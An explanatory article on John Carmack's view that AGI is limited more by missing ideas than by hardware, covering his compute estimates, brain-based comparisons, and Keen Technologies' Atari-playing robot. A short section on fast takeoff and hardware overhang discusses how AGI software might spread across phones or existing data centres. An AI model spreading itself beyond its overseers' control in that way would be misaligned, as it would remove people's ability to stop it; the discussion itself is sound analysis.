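# John Carmack's view that existing computing hardware is already sufficient for AGI

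## What Carmack has claimed about hardware and AGI

John Carmack is an American programmer who co-founded the game studio id Software and wrote the engines behind Doom and Quake. Since 2022 he has run Keen Technologies, a small Dallas research company that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do any intellectual task a human can. Carmack thinks AGI is limited more by a handful of undiscovered ideas than by a shortage of computers. In his best-known remarks on the subject, from 2022 and 2023, he comes close to the stronger claim that existing hardware is already enough, but he doesn't make it.

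Much of Carmack's earlier work was getting ordinary computers to do things that seemed to need better ones. In the 1990s his games drew fast 3D scenes on home PCs and helped create a market for graphics chips. In Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), he takes some pride in the thought that Quake drove the development of those chips and indirectly led to modern AI. According to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's announcement *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), the techniques in his 2012 Oculus Rift virtual reality prototype let low-cost headsets outperform exotic professional ones. He later worked for Meta, which bought Oculus, and left in December 2022 to concentrate on Keen.

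That record is not evidence of how much computing a mind needs, and Carmack himself has distinguished AGI from his earlier work. In *Exclusive Q&A*, a February 2023 interview with the regional business magazine Dallas Innovates, he said that he had a clear line of sight to the goal with games, rockets and virtual reality, but that with AGI "nobody knows how to do it."

### Networks, chips and compute

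A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a game screen, into an output, such as a joystick move. It does this by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors, called parameters or weights, then adds up the results and passes on the sum. Large networks have hundreds of billions of parameters.

Training a network means setting its parameters. In the most common method, the computer tries the network on an example, measures the error in the output, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the network means using the finished parameters to produce outputs. Training a large model takes far more calculation than producing one answer with it, so "enough hardware" can mean two very different amounts, depending on whether the hardware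 has to train the model or only run it.

Both jobs consist mostly of multiplications and additions that graphics processors (GPUs) can do at the same time. Engineers designed GPUs to work out the colours of many pixels at once, and AI developers now train and run most of their models on them. In AI, "compute" means the amount of calculation used or available, measured in operations or in chips and hours.

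Training and running are harder to separate in the kind of system Carmack has in mind, because a machine that ran it would also be training it. In *John Carmack*, an August 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he contrasted today's models, which developers train once and then use, with a living being that keeps learning all its life.

### His two tests and his odds

Carmack uses two tests for AGI, one much harder than the other. He calls the easier one "signs of life." He described to Fridman a system on the level of a toddler with a learning disability, which could interact with a favourite television show or video game and which people could teach in a recognisably human-like way. In the 2023 interview, he described the toddler as a conscious being that can learn from others but cannot do multiplication.

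He sets the bar this low because he expects that engineers and developmental psychologists could work on such a creature in ways that nobody can work on a child. They could go back to an earlier saved copy when a lesson went badly, or try two curricula side by side and keep the better one. From that point, he told Fridman, AGI would be "a done deal." Elsewhere in the 2023 interview he describes a target well beyond a struggling toddler, a being that most people would recognise as intelligent, conscious and roughly on the human level.

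Carmack's higher test is the "universal remote worker," an AI that can do anything a person does through a computer without physical contact. Customers would order these workers as they now order cloud servers (for example, "five Franks today and 10 Amys"), and the workers would join video meetings. Carmack does not think AGI needs a robot body, but he wants it to respond in real time, at something like 30 frames per second, so that people can talk with it and teach it. Hardware that could produce human-level thought only at a hundredth of human speed would not meet this requirement.

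Carmack's odds are for signs of life, meaning AI at the level of a toddler, rather than for AI that can do a worker's job. Around 2019 or 2020 he gave a 50 per cent chance that signs of life would appear somewhere in the world in 2030. In August 2022 he raised this to 55 or 60 per cent, citing "a little sense of acceleration." In February 2023 he said 60 per cent for 2030 and 95 per cent for 2050, and added that the first success need not have any large economic effect. These odds cover the whole field, and he put his own chance of getting there at perhaps "a couple percent."

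Later statements are less precise. Amii's announcement of September 2023 says that Carmack and his new partner, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, were working towards a "genuine AI prototype by 2030". The trade press turned this goal into a prediction. Rob Thubron wrote in *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030* that Carmack believes AGI will be shown off around that year. Carmack's notes for his May 2025 talk at Upper Bound, Amii's annual conference in Edmonton, give no odds. His latest clear figures are therefore those from early 2023, which are nearly four years old.

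### The hardware statements, 2019 to 2023

"Enough hardware" can mean at least three things. The data-centre reading is that enough hardware exists in large installations that a rich company can build or rent. A stronger claim, the common-hardware reading, is that enough of it is cheap and widespread, within reach of a small firm or a university department. The strongest is the one-machine reading, that a single workstation, or even a phone, would do. Carmack's position in 2022 was roughly that the data-centre reading was right and the one-machine reading absurd.

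Carmack's first public statement about AGI, a short post in November 2019 announcing that he would work on the problem, did not mention computers. He called AGI possible and "enormously valuable," gave himself a "non-negligible chance" of making a difference, and said he wanted to try a problem whose solution was not in sight. The programmer Simon Willison has kept the text of the post on a weblog.

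Carmack gave his fullest account in the Fridman interview. He bet that fewer than six key insights were missing, and said that combining them with "GPUs at scale" and the data that everyone can already get would produce something that behaves like a human being or a living creature. He thought a human-level system would probably take thousands of GPUs to run, but acknowledged that people were "still all guessing" about the compute. He expected the first such systems to be "hugely expensive," so that only businesses would hire them.

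Some researchers fear a fast takeoff, in which an AI gains power or spreads so quickly that nobody can react. Carmack found this implausible, partly because a system of thousands of GPUs needs a data centre, and data centres take years to build. Fridman asked whether the code might spread across the world's phones instead. Carmack answered that a million phones could perhaps hold such a system, but the slow connections between them might make it run at a thousandth of the speed, far slower than human thought.

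He also predicted that the source code would fit on a thumb drive, and that anyone who stole it would still have to build the right data centre to use it. He thinks the program for AGI will be small, tens of thousands of lines, but he expected the hardware that runs it to be big. The interview fits the reading that AGI would need a data centre and contradicts the reading that it could run on one machine.

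Carmack suggested that AGI may not need very large machines in a fireside chat where he announced his company, Keen. According to a listener's transcription, he said that the data was not that large and that the compute was "probably not that large in the larger scheme of things." The exact date of the chat is uncertain, but it was most likely in the second half of 2022, since *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* (2022), published by Dallas Innovates on 22 August, reported Keen's first funding round of $20 million.

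He based his argument there on data. He said that a year of life at 30 frames per second is about a billion frames, which fits on a thumb drive, and that a one-year-old is already visibly conscious and intelligent. With the right algorithm, then, AGI should not require all the data on the internet. His arithmetic works if the frames are small, since a year has about 946 million of them and a one-terabyte drive has room for roughly a kilobyte each. But learning from little data can still take a lot of compute, because a learner can go over the same frames many times or process each one heavily. Carmack was right to say "probably". His phrase "not that large" is also too vague to show whether he meant data-centre or common hardware, because a few thousand GPUs might count as "not that large" compared with what the biggest companies own.

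Carmack came closest to the common-hardware reading in the February 2023 interview. He said he strongly believed the world was "within a decade of having reasonably commonly available sufficient hardware," that the code would be modest in size, and that enough people were working on the problem. This forecast, which runs to early 2033, implies that sufficient hardware was not yet common when he spoke, but leaves open whether it already existed somewhere less accessible. He also gave signs of life a 60 per cent chance for 2030, up to three years before his deadline for common hardware, which suggests he thought sufficient hardware might exist before it was common.

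It is less clear what he meant by "commonly available." Six months earlier he had told Fridman that AGI-type calculations would become a thousand times more cost-effective over "the next couple decades," and that an AI worker would cost about a dollar an hour only after that improvement. Unless he had since changed his mind, he expected the hardware of 2033 to be within reach of many organisations but still too expensive for a household. In the Fridman interview he also said he was putting off large-scale experiments because he wanted to find the missing insights before wasting $100 million of someone else's money on a warehouse full of GPUs. He planned to "throw some scale at it" later.

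In September 2023, when Keen and Amii announced the partnership with Sutton, Carmack said that the AI field was "awash in capital, compute, and data" but still dominated by "fashions that may yet hinder important breakthroughs." The remark points to ideas as the bottleneck more firmly than anything he had said before. But he was describing how much compute the industry had, which could be plenty for its current projects and still too little for AGI. The remark gives some support to the data-centre reading and doesn't bear on the other two.

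### Whether he has said that the hardware already exists

Carmack's notes for his May 2025 talk are long and cover Keen's research in detail, but they don't state that AGI-capable hardware already exists. The talk would have been a natural place to say so if he had come to believe it. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), the page for the recorded talk, summarises it as a case for working on unsolved problems in AI under the conditions of physical reality.

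Carmack's remarks on hardware in the notes partly support the view that existing hardware is sufficient and partly count against it. His list of missteps includes avoiding larger experiments for too long and spending too much time on local GPUs before moving to remote machines. He writes that running many copies of an environment at once should make learning much faster and "is important for training an AGI." But he also holds that an algorithm that cannot learn from a single environment has something wrong with it, compared with animals, and that researchers should find out what. On this account, more compute speeds up learning but does not fix a faulty method.

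Out of context, some of Carmack's later material could be mistaken for a claim that one machine is enough for AGI. At Upper Bound in May 2025, he presented a robot that plays a real Atari console, with one laptop doing all the learning in real time. But the laptop is only learning an Atari game, and according to the notes, no system today can replicate fundamental things that cats and dogs do. That month he also wrote on X that more of the world than people imagine "could run on outdated hardware" if programmers made efficiency a priority. Slashdot reported that he was responding to a thought experiment in which the supply of new processors stops, and that he proposed rewriting inefficient commercial software. He was not discussing AGI, and he warned that innovative products would become much rarer without "super cheap and scalable compute."

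The most ambitious hardware goal connected with Keen comes from Oak Lab, Richard Sutton's new company. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (The Next Web, July 2026) reported that Sutton had left Keen to found Oak Lab, which aims to build a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Sutton described the new company's path as "slightly different" from Keen's. No comparable figure from Carmack accompanies Oak Lab's target.

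The claim that today's hardware is already sufficient is an inference from Carmack's remarks. In 2022 he said he expected a human-level system to need thousands of GPUs, and data centres of that size were already appearing. If his estimate is right, enough hardware existed then and only the ideas were missing. This inference is reasonable if "existing hardware" means data centres, and stronger for a toddler-level system, which would need less. But Carmack called his estimate a guess, and it was for running a human-level system, with no separate figure for the lifetime of experience the system would need first. The missing ideas will also determine how much computation AGI needs, and nobody had them when he made the estimate.

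## His estimates of the compute needed and the comparison with the brain

### From synapses to parameters

Carmack bases his estimate that a human-level system would need thousands of GPUs on the size of the brain, which has about 86 billion neurons connected by as many as 100 trillion synapses. Learning changes the strength of a synapse much as training changes the value of a model parameter, so he treats synapses and parameters as roughly comparable.

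In his 2023 interview with Dallas Innovates, he compared the brain with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He said GPT-3 had 160 billion parameters and that computers might have "a factor of 500 more or so to go." The exact factor is 625, or about 570 using GPT-3's published size of 175 billion parameters.

He called this gap "extremely pessimistic," because brains do many things that matter little for intelligence, and do them slowly and sloppily. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, he said that researchers have reasonable estimates of what some sensory parts of the brain do, and that a computer can do the same work with fewer weights. He expected similar savings elsewhere in the brain, though he admitted that nobody has the "formula" for the neocortex, the outer layer that handles language and planning.

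The savings in vision may not carry over to the rest of the neocortex. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains these savings in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Each small patch of the visual cortex has to learn separately to detect edges, while a program can learn this once and reuse the same parameters across the whole image. But the visual cortex is only about 18 per cent of the neocortex, and Byrnes had no comparably simple explanation for most of the rest.

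### Why thousands of GPUs

Carmack did not show how he got from synapses to GPUs, but a rough calculation, not his own, gives a similar number. If each of 100 trillion synapses is represented by a 2-byte parameter, the parameters take up 200 terabytes. A large data-centre GPU in 2022 had 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the network would take 2,500 of them to hold it. Training would need more memory.

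Memory speed gives a similar number of GPUs. A GPU of that period could read one or two trillion bytes a second from its memory, so it could read all 80 gigabytes about 12 to 25 times a second. If every frame used every parameter, 2,500 GPUs would fall a little short of the 30 frames per second that Carmack wants. If a tenth of the parameters were enough, as his remarks about sloppy brains might suggest, a few hundred GPUs would do. His estimate of "thousands" therefore allows for a network nearly as large as the brain, though he doubts it has to be that large.

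He also said that such a cluster might run "a clan of 128" minds at once, because of memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its stored parameters. GPUs calculate much faster than they read. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Jacob Cannell's figures for 2022, which come to about 1,000 operations per byte fetched. A GPU running one mind would therefore be idle most of the time, until more parameters arrived. If it runs 128, it can fetch each parameter once and apply it to all of them in nearly the same time. Carmack noted that this depends on how sparse the network is. In a sparse network, each input uses only a few of the parameters, so different minds would often need different ones and share fewer reads.

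The 128 minds in a batch also have to share one set of parameters, which is a serious restriction for a system that keeps learning all its life. If each mind changed its own parameters as it learned, the cluster would soon need 128 separate sets, and most of the saving would be lost. Carmack mentioned that they could all learn together instead. They could then collect a year of experience in about three days, but 128 short, parallel stretches may teach less than one continuous year.

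### What an hour would cost

Carmack thought an AGI might cost $1,000 an hour at first. He was "completely confident" that better packaging and chips designed for the purpose would deliver the thousandfold improvement needed to bring this down to a dollar an hour. Over two decades, that means halving the cost about every two years.

Carmack did not make clear whether the $1,000 an hour was for one mind or the whole cluster. The second reading is closer to rental prices. Byrnes noted in early 2023 that eight linked A100 GPUs, a standard data-centre model, cost less than $10 an hour to rent. At $10 an hour for eight, 2,500 GPUs would cost about $3,100 an hour, or $24 for each of 128 minds. If each mind cost $1,000 an hour, the cluster would cost $128,000 an hour, about 40 times the rental price. But Carmack also said that at a dollar an hour he would want an "entourage" of AIs, which sounds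 like a price for each. The two readings differ by a factor of 128, which is about 14 years of progress at the rate he expected.

### A year of video and 40 megabytes of DNA

Carmack's claim that a year of sight fits on a thumb drive depends on compression. An uncompressed 128-by-128-pixel colour image takes up 49 kilobytes, and a year of video at that size would take up about 46 terabytes. Ordinary video software can compress it enough to fit on a one-terabyte drive, because each frame is mostly the same as the one before. His claim is therefore plausible for small, low-quality video.

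The compression also supports his broader point, since it means a year of sight contains much less new information than you would expect from the number of frames. But compression saves little computing, because a network that learns from images has to process the decompressed frames.

Carmack expects the program for AGI to be tens of thousands of lines long, compared with 20 to 30 million for the Chrome browser. He argues this partly from the size of the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. He estimates the brain's share at about 40 megabytes, "not tightly coded." But 40 megabytes could hold about a million lines of ordinary code, so the genome figure alone allows a program far longer than he predicts. His better evidence is that the core code of systems such as GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold is thousands of lines long, although it relies on large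 software frameworks that other people wrote.

A short program can still need an enormous computer. Carmack himself describes the brain as "a simple program exploited at massive scale." The genome argument is mainly about how much researchers have to discover, and is little help in estimating the hardware they will need afterwards.

The estimate also leaves out the compute needed to find the program. Evolution produced those 40 megabytes through selection among animals over hundreds of millions of years. If researchers had to repeat much of that search on computers, they would need far more compute than it takes to train one mind. Carmack leaves the search out because he expects people to find the missing ideas by thinking, experimenting and rereading neglected papers.

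Byrnes mostly agrees with Carmack. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that the cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm, simple enough to fit in a small genome. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans invented farming and rockets, which their ancestors never needed. This is good evidence that the algorithm is general, but weaker evidence that it is easy to find, because humans and chimpanzees both inherited the results of a much longer search. Developing AGI should take less search than evolution did, since evolution was not directed at intelligence and researchers can study the brains it produced. But researchers may still have to do some of that search themselves, through failed experiments.

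### Other estimates for running a mind

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). He measured computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. His main method counts spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send. He assumed that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and that each receives a spike every one to ten seconds, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes received across all synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each spike received, he estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

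Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10 per cent. His other methods were less reliable. One of them, scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's output, gave 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which he took as weak evidence that his main range was too low.

These are estimates of how much compute would be sufficient. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough but not the minimum needed. He counted the ability to learn new tasks as part of running the system, which fits Carmack's idea of a system that learns throughout its life. Carlsmith left out the compute needed to create the system.

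Carmack's estimate is high by this measure. Carlsmith notes that a V100, a GPU that cost about $10,000, could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them would reach Carlsmith's central estimate, and a cluster of 2,500 would provide 250 times as much. Memory accounts for most of the difference. Carlsmith assumed that the machine would have enough memory and bandwidth to use its processors fully, whereas ten V100s could hold only a tiny fraction of a network with 100 trillion parameters. Carmack's figure makes sense if AGI needs a parameter for most synapses, but otherwise it is probably much too high.

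In his 2023 essay, Byrnes gave a 75 per cent chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU, could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed, assuming people had already spent a few years making the software efficient. Carmack was describing the first, expensive systems, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

For processing speed, Byrnes started from Carlsmith's method and settled on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit, about what an RTX 4090 can do. He thinks programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could implement it directly, without imitating each neuron. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

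Carmack estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. He reasoned that at least a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model, such as vocabulary and facts, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10 billion bits. The whole cortex would then hold at most ten times as much, or roughly 10 gigabytes. As a cross-check, a person who permanently remembered 100 bits every second for 25 years would store about the same amount. An RTX 4090 could read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

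Cannell objected in the comments that the amount a brain knows does not determine the size of an efficient circuit for using that knowledge, because compressed information takes up less memory but usually needs more calculation to use. The brain's connections are also sparse, and GPUs reach their top speeds only on dense blocks of numbers, so most of their operations would be multiplications by zero. Cannell calculated that an RTX 4090 would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to imitate the brain this way, and that memory bandwidth alone would raise the requirement to about 100 of the cards. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 seems to accomplish more with each operation than the brain's language areas do, which would be odd if the brain's extra synapses were there to reduce calculation.

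Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, assumed one byte per synapse and calculated that the parameters would take up 68 terabytes. By his count, 17 data-centre GPUs could do the arithmetic, but holding the parameters would take about 960, which would cost perhaps $50 million in total. That cost is close to the low end of Carmack's estimate, and nearly all of it is again for memory.

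Byrnes corrected his essay in June 2024 after a reader pointed him to Kim Peek, an American who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He raised his limit on stored information to 100 gigabytes and accepted that a learner also needs spare capacity to keep track of many possible explanations, most of which turn out to be wrong. He kept his 75 per cent figure, saying that he had already allowed for errors of this size. An RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so a mind near the new limit would not fit on one card without further compression. A handful of cards therefore seems a safer estimate than one, but the new limit is still far from requiring thousands.

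### What training would add

None of these figures measures the compute needed to train a mind. One way to estimate that is to multiply the compute a brain uses per second by the number of seconds a person spends learning. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a year of life comes to about 3 × 10²² operations, a tenth of the 3 × 10²³ that Cannell gives for training GPT-3. Thirty years come to about 10²⁴, or about three times the GPT-3 figure. If an artificial learner were as efficient as a child, data centres that existed in 2022 could have trained it.

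Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, gave several estimates of the compute needed for training in a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors. The lowest was based on a human lifetime. The highest, about 10⁴¹ operations, was the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, which assume that a network roughly the size of the brain would need far more experience than a person does, as neural networks did at the time. The resulting forecast centred on the 2050s.

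That forecast now looks too late. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a largely favourable review, says that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" and that most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. A harsher reply, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), argues that the compute required for AGI was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it "seriously wrong." If Cotra's middle estimates were too high, that helps Carmack's case. But her forecast could also be too late because spending grew or algorithms improved faster than she expected, so a late forecast does not by itself show that AGI needs less compute.

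Byrnes expects training to take very little compute. Raising a child to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the same ratio is several hundred million. Byrnes had no good explanation for the difference, but in *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that AGI will be closer to the human case and that one gaming GPU will be enough even to train it from scratch. His hardware estimate comes from his 2023 essay, and the prediction also depends on a learning algorithm that nobody has yet found. Carmack's plans would use more compute. He told Dallas Innovates that once he had small systems pointing in the right direction, he would put "an entire lifetime of information and experience" through a larger one.

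### Fast takeoff and the hardware overhang

Carmack based his case against a fast takeoff on his GPU estimate and the years it takes to build data centres. He added that cloud companies in 2022 could not supply hundreds of clusters of a thousand GPUs each on demand. He also said engineers would design the software around particular chips and connections, so it could not simply move to another site.

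This argument is weaker if enough hardware already exists, a situation researchers call a hardware overhang. Once somebody finds the missing ideas, the software can run on machines that companies built for other purposes. At 2,500 GPUs per cluster, a site with 100,000 GPUs could run 40 clusters. If each cluster runs a batch of 128 minds, the site could run about 5,000. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that developing AGI sooner could slow the takeoff because the overhang would be smaller. Byrnes thinks it is too late for that because he expects gaming PCs to be sufficient, and many people already own them.

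If Carmack's estimate is right, AGI would not run on home computers. It could still spread quickly through existing data centres, except where owners refused to run it or the software needed time to adapt. The more confident he is that today's hardware is sufficient, the less he can expect construction delays to slow a takeoff.

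## The ideas he thinks are missing and how Keen Technologies looks for them

### Fewer than six insights

Carmack thinks the lack of a few simple ideas, rather than hardware, is delaying AGI. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, he bet that fewer than six key insights were missing and said each could probably fit on the back of an envelope. A few months later, he told Dallas Innovates that about half a dozen remained.

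He bases the number on the recent history of the field. Around 2019 he spent a week programming the basic methods of machine learning from scratch. He then worked through about 40 papers that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, had recommended as 90 per cent of what mattered. He came away thinking that a decade of progress rested on a handful of fairly simple techniques, and he expects the remaining ones to be similar. The remaining ones may be harder, since researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. Carmack has not listed the missing ideas, so nobody can check his count.

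He also expects that clear forerunners of the missing ideas are already in the published literature. He says researchers gave up on some promising work from the 1970s to the 1990s because they were testing it on one-megahertz computers with networks of a dozen neurons. He imagines the solution might combine an early paper with a result from animal training, something from neuroscience and a good curriculum.

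This makes it harder to separate ideas from hardware. If a good idea can fail for decades because computers are too small, researchers need a certain amount of compute just to recognise that it is good. A small laboratory could reject the right idea today for the same reason.

### What he can name and what he cannot

In the Fridman interview, Carmack named memory, an internal source of reward, and lifelong learning as missing abilities.

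His example was Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that used one network to play Atari games and do many other tasks. Gato learned the games by imitating other programs, which had learned from reward formulas that people wrote for each game. It had no equivalent of the interest that leads a child to choose Atari over anything else on a summer afternoon. Carmack thinks an artificial colleague would need something like that interest, because nobody can write a formula that scores its contribution to a strategy meeting.

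In 2023 he added goals and planning to the list. By 2025 he was also stressing transfer, which means using what a system learned on one task to learn another faster.

These are all abilities, and an insight would be a way of producing one. Carmack admits that he lacks most of these insights. He told Dallas Innovates that he did not know how to combine learning a model of the world by watching it with learning to act in it. He also did not know how learning from rewards fits together with learning from labelled examples and unlabelled data, as these seem to do in people. He had a couple of "plausible insights", which he did not describe, and called the path ahead "murky and cloudy."

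He may also have become less sure about deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. In 2023 he thought it would almost certainly provide the tools for AGI. In the slides for his May 2025 talk, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, he asked whether neural networks and backpropagation, the standard method of working out how to adjust each parameter, were "even the right thing." The question doesn't show that he has changed his mind, but if the answer were no, his hardware estimate would lose much of its basis, since it treats synapses and parameters as comparable.

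### Keen's money and people

Keen raised $20 million from investors including Sequoia Capital and the chip designer Jim Keller, according to Amii. Carmack says he told them only that he had a "non-negligible chance" of working out some of the important things. He promised no near-term products and expected the work to take a decade, so he did not want to spend the money in two years. He compared himself to one of the random starting points in machine learning, where a program that starts from a different place sometimes finds a better solution.

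This budget suits Carmack's plan to find the insights first and spend $100 million on GPUs later. It lets Keen compare learning methods, but not check his estimate of what a human-level system needs. At early 2023 rental prices, the whole $20 million would pay for a 2,500-GPU cluster for about nine months, with nothing left for salaries.

In May 2025 Keen had six researchers: Carmack, Richard Sutton, Joseph Modayil, Khurram Javed, Gloria Kennickell and Lucas Nestler. Carmack had first planned to have programs learn from television as well as games, but by then he had decided to leave video for later. He considered his work with Sega Master System games one of his missteps, and the team had settled on games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977.

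According to Notes by Lex's *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots*, a blog post about the talk, DeepMind had programs playing some of the Atari games at human level in 2013 and nearly all of them in 2020. Carmack accepts that programs reach high scores on most of the games given enough time, but he is more interested in how long they take and what they can carry over to the next game. The games are varied, and years of published results make comparison easy. He avoided Pokémon and Minecraft partly because they tempt researchers to read the game's internal data instead of the screen.

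### A robot that plays Atari

In most research on game-playing programs, the game stops while the program decides what to do. Carmack objects that "reality is not a turn-based game," and Keen built a robot to remove the pause. A camera films the screen, a computer chooses a move, and three small motors move an ordinary Atari joystick.

The laptop in the May 2025 version had an RTX 4090 GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the program made one decision every four frames. Carmack reported that it learned decently within a few hours. He also found that the best programs from simulated Atari did poorly once he added a delay between choosing a move and making it. Reading the score from the screen was the hardest part, so the team built its own display, which signals rewards with coded tags beside the game.

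Carmack wrote in the Keen Technologies slides that human-level play looked feasible, "especially if talking to a remote big GPU." This weakens the case that very small hardware would be enough for AGI, because he expected a larger machine to help even with a single game from around 1980. But one large GPU has far less computing power than a data centre, so the remark is weak evidence of how much AGI would need.

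Keen published the design, the code and a set of results in June 2026. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, probably without the computer, which was now a desktop with an AMD chip. The paper reports a delay of about 165 milliseconds between an image appearing on the screen and the joystick moving, which is close to human reaction time but excludes the time a network takes to choose the move.

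Their program chooses moves by estimating future reward. Its network takes in a small colour image, blended with the preceding ones, and a summary of the program's recent moves, and produces a single number. The program compares this number for the possible moves and picks the best move, except that about one time in 64 it moves at random to explore.

It also stores its experience in a replay buffer. Every four frames, it takes 16 moments from the buffer, the four most recent and 12 chosen at random. For each moment, it adds the rewards from the next 12 frames to the network's estimate of the rewards after that, counting later rewards slightly less. It then adjusts the parameters to bring the network's estimate for that moment closer to this total.

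The program learned six games: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. The team did four or five runs per game, each lasting five and a half hours. The runs totaled about 145 hours, and nobody had to intervene. The program improved on every game, and repeated runs gave similar results. But Javed and colleagues published the average reward per step rather than final game scores, and did not compare the program with human players, so it is still unclear whether Carmack was right about human-level play.

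The experiment shows that a cheap computer can learn a simple task in real time. By a rough count from the published layer sizes, the network has between 3 and 15 million parameters, millions of times fewer than the brain's 100 trillion synapses. A toddler-level system would have to learn speech and learn about objects and other people, and nobody knows how much more hardware that would take than Pong.

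Keen built a robot even though Carmack had told Fridman in 2022 that working in real time with physical objects was "an enormous handicap," and that he would almost write off anyone who made it central to an AGI effort. The robot had the kind of trouble he expected. The motors' plastic gears and the joystick kept wearing out until the team made the movements gentler.

The robot also cannot play faster than real time. Researchers often train programs in simulation for hundreds of millions of frames, and at the robot's 30 frames per second, even 100 million would take 39 days of non-stop play.

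Carmack has not reversed his view. He called the robot "kind of a stunt" in 2025, and the games still run in an emulator. The robot is useful because it exposes learning methods to delays and small irregularities that simulations usually leave out. It also led him to challenge people who think AGI in robot bodies is close. Notes by Lex quotes him as saying they should ask their dancing humanoid to pick up a joystick and learn an obscure video game.

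### The problems he reports as open

Carmack says that learning several games one after another is much harder than learning them in parallel. The games share one set of parameters, so an adjustment that improves play in the second game can worsen play in the first. Researchers can get around this by telling the program which game it is playing, giving it separate parameters for each game, or resetting parts of the training when the game changes. Carmack rules these methods out, and they would be little use to a system in everyday life, where it isn't told when a new task begins.

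A large replay buffer might help, because the program could keep practising old games from memory. Carmack thinks terabytes of storage is reasonable. At the image size Keen uses, one terabyte holds about eight days of uncompressed play, so a system that learned for years would have to compress its memories or choose which to keep. He also warns that a program trained only on stored experience can build "a coherent fantasy untested by reality," because it bases new estimates on its own earlier ones and never checks them by playing.

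Transfer is a separate problem from forgetting, because a network could forget nothing about its old games and still be slow to learn a new one. A system that has played games for years should not "play like an idiot" when it starts a new one, but earlier training sometimes slows later learning, an effect researchers call negative transfer. Carmack again cites Gato, where training a new network from scratch on an unfamiliar game worked better than adapting the one already trained on many games.

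Most programs that learn Atari games also depend on frequent points, while people often ignore the score until the end. In a few games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning anything, so random exploration rarely succeeds. Carmack points out that any game becomes this hard if the program receives its reward only when it loses a life or the game ends. He thinks most human tasks are like this. One possible answer is to reward curiosity, including curiosity about which game to play next. This returns to the inner source of reward he described in 2022.

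More compute should help with sparse rewards, because a program could try more moves. Carmack's case that ideas matter more than hardware is strongest for negative transfer, where additional training causes the problem and more compute is less obviously useful.

To measure progress, he proposed a new benchmark, though he put question marks after the main numbers. A program would play eight games in sequence and repeat the cycle three times, spending 400,000 frames on each game per cycle, for a total of 9.6 million frames, or about 44 hours of play at normal speed. Only scores from the last cycle would count, and the program would still be learning during it. Carmack wanted to compare the results with BBF, an algorithm that learns each Atari game from scratch in about two hours of play. A program that remembers and transfers what it has learned should easily beat BBF on its third visit to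 a game. If it did worse, its earlier experience would have held it back.

It is unclear whether Keen built the benchmark. Javed and colleagues did not use it in the 2026 paper, where each agent learned a single game. The closest test they ran was moving trained agents to a second robot of the same design. Performance fell on all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. When the team let agents keep learning on the new robot in two of the games, performance improved. This is good evidence that continued learning helps with small changes in the world, but moving from one game to another is a much larger change.

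### Sutton's departure and Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed, the first author of the Physical Atari paper, announced on 13 July 2026 that they were leaving Keen to found Oak Lab. The Next Web reported that Sutton praised Carmack and Keen in the announcement. Cole (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, quotes him as saying that Oak Lab, like Keen, believes in reinforcement learning and in intelligence that comes from "run-time experience." But he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and, in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, said they need "a thorough reworking." Neither article includes a response from Carmack.

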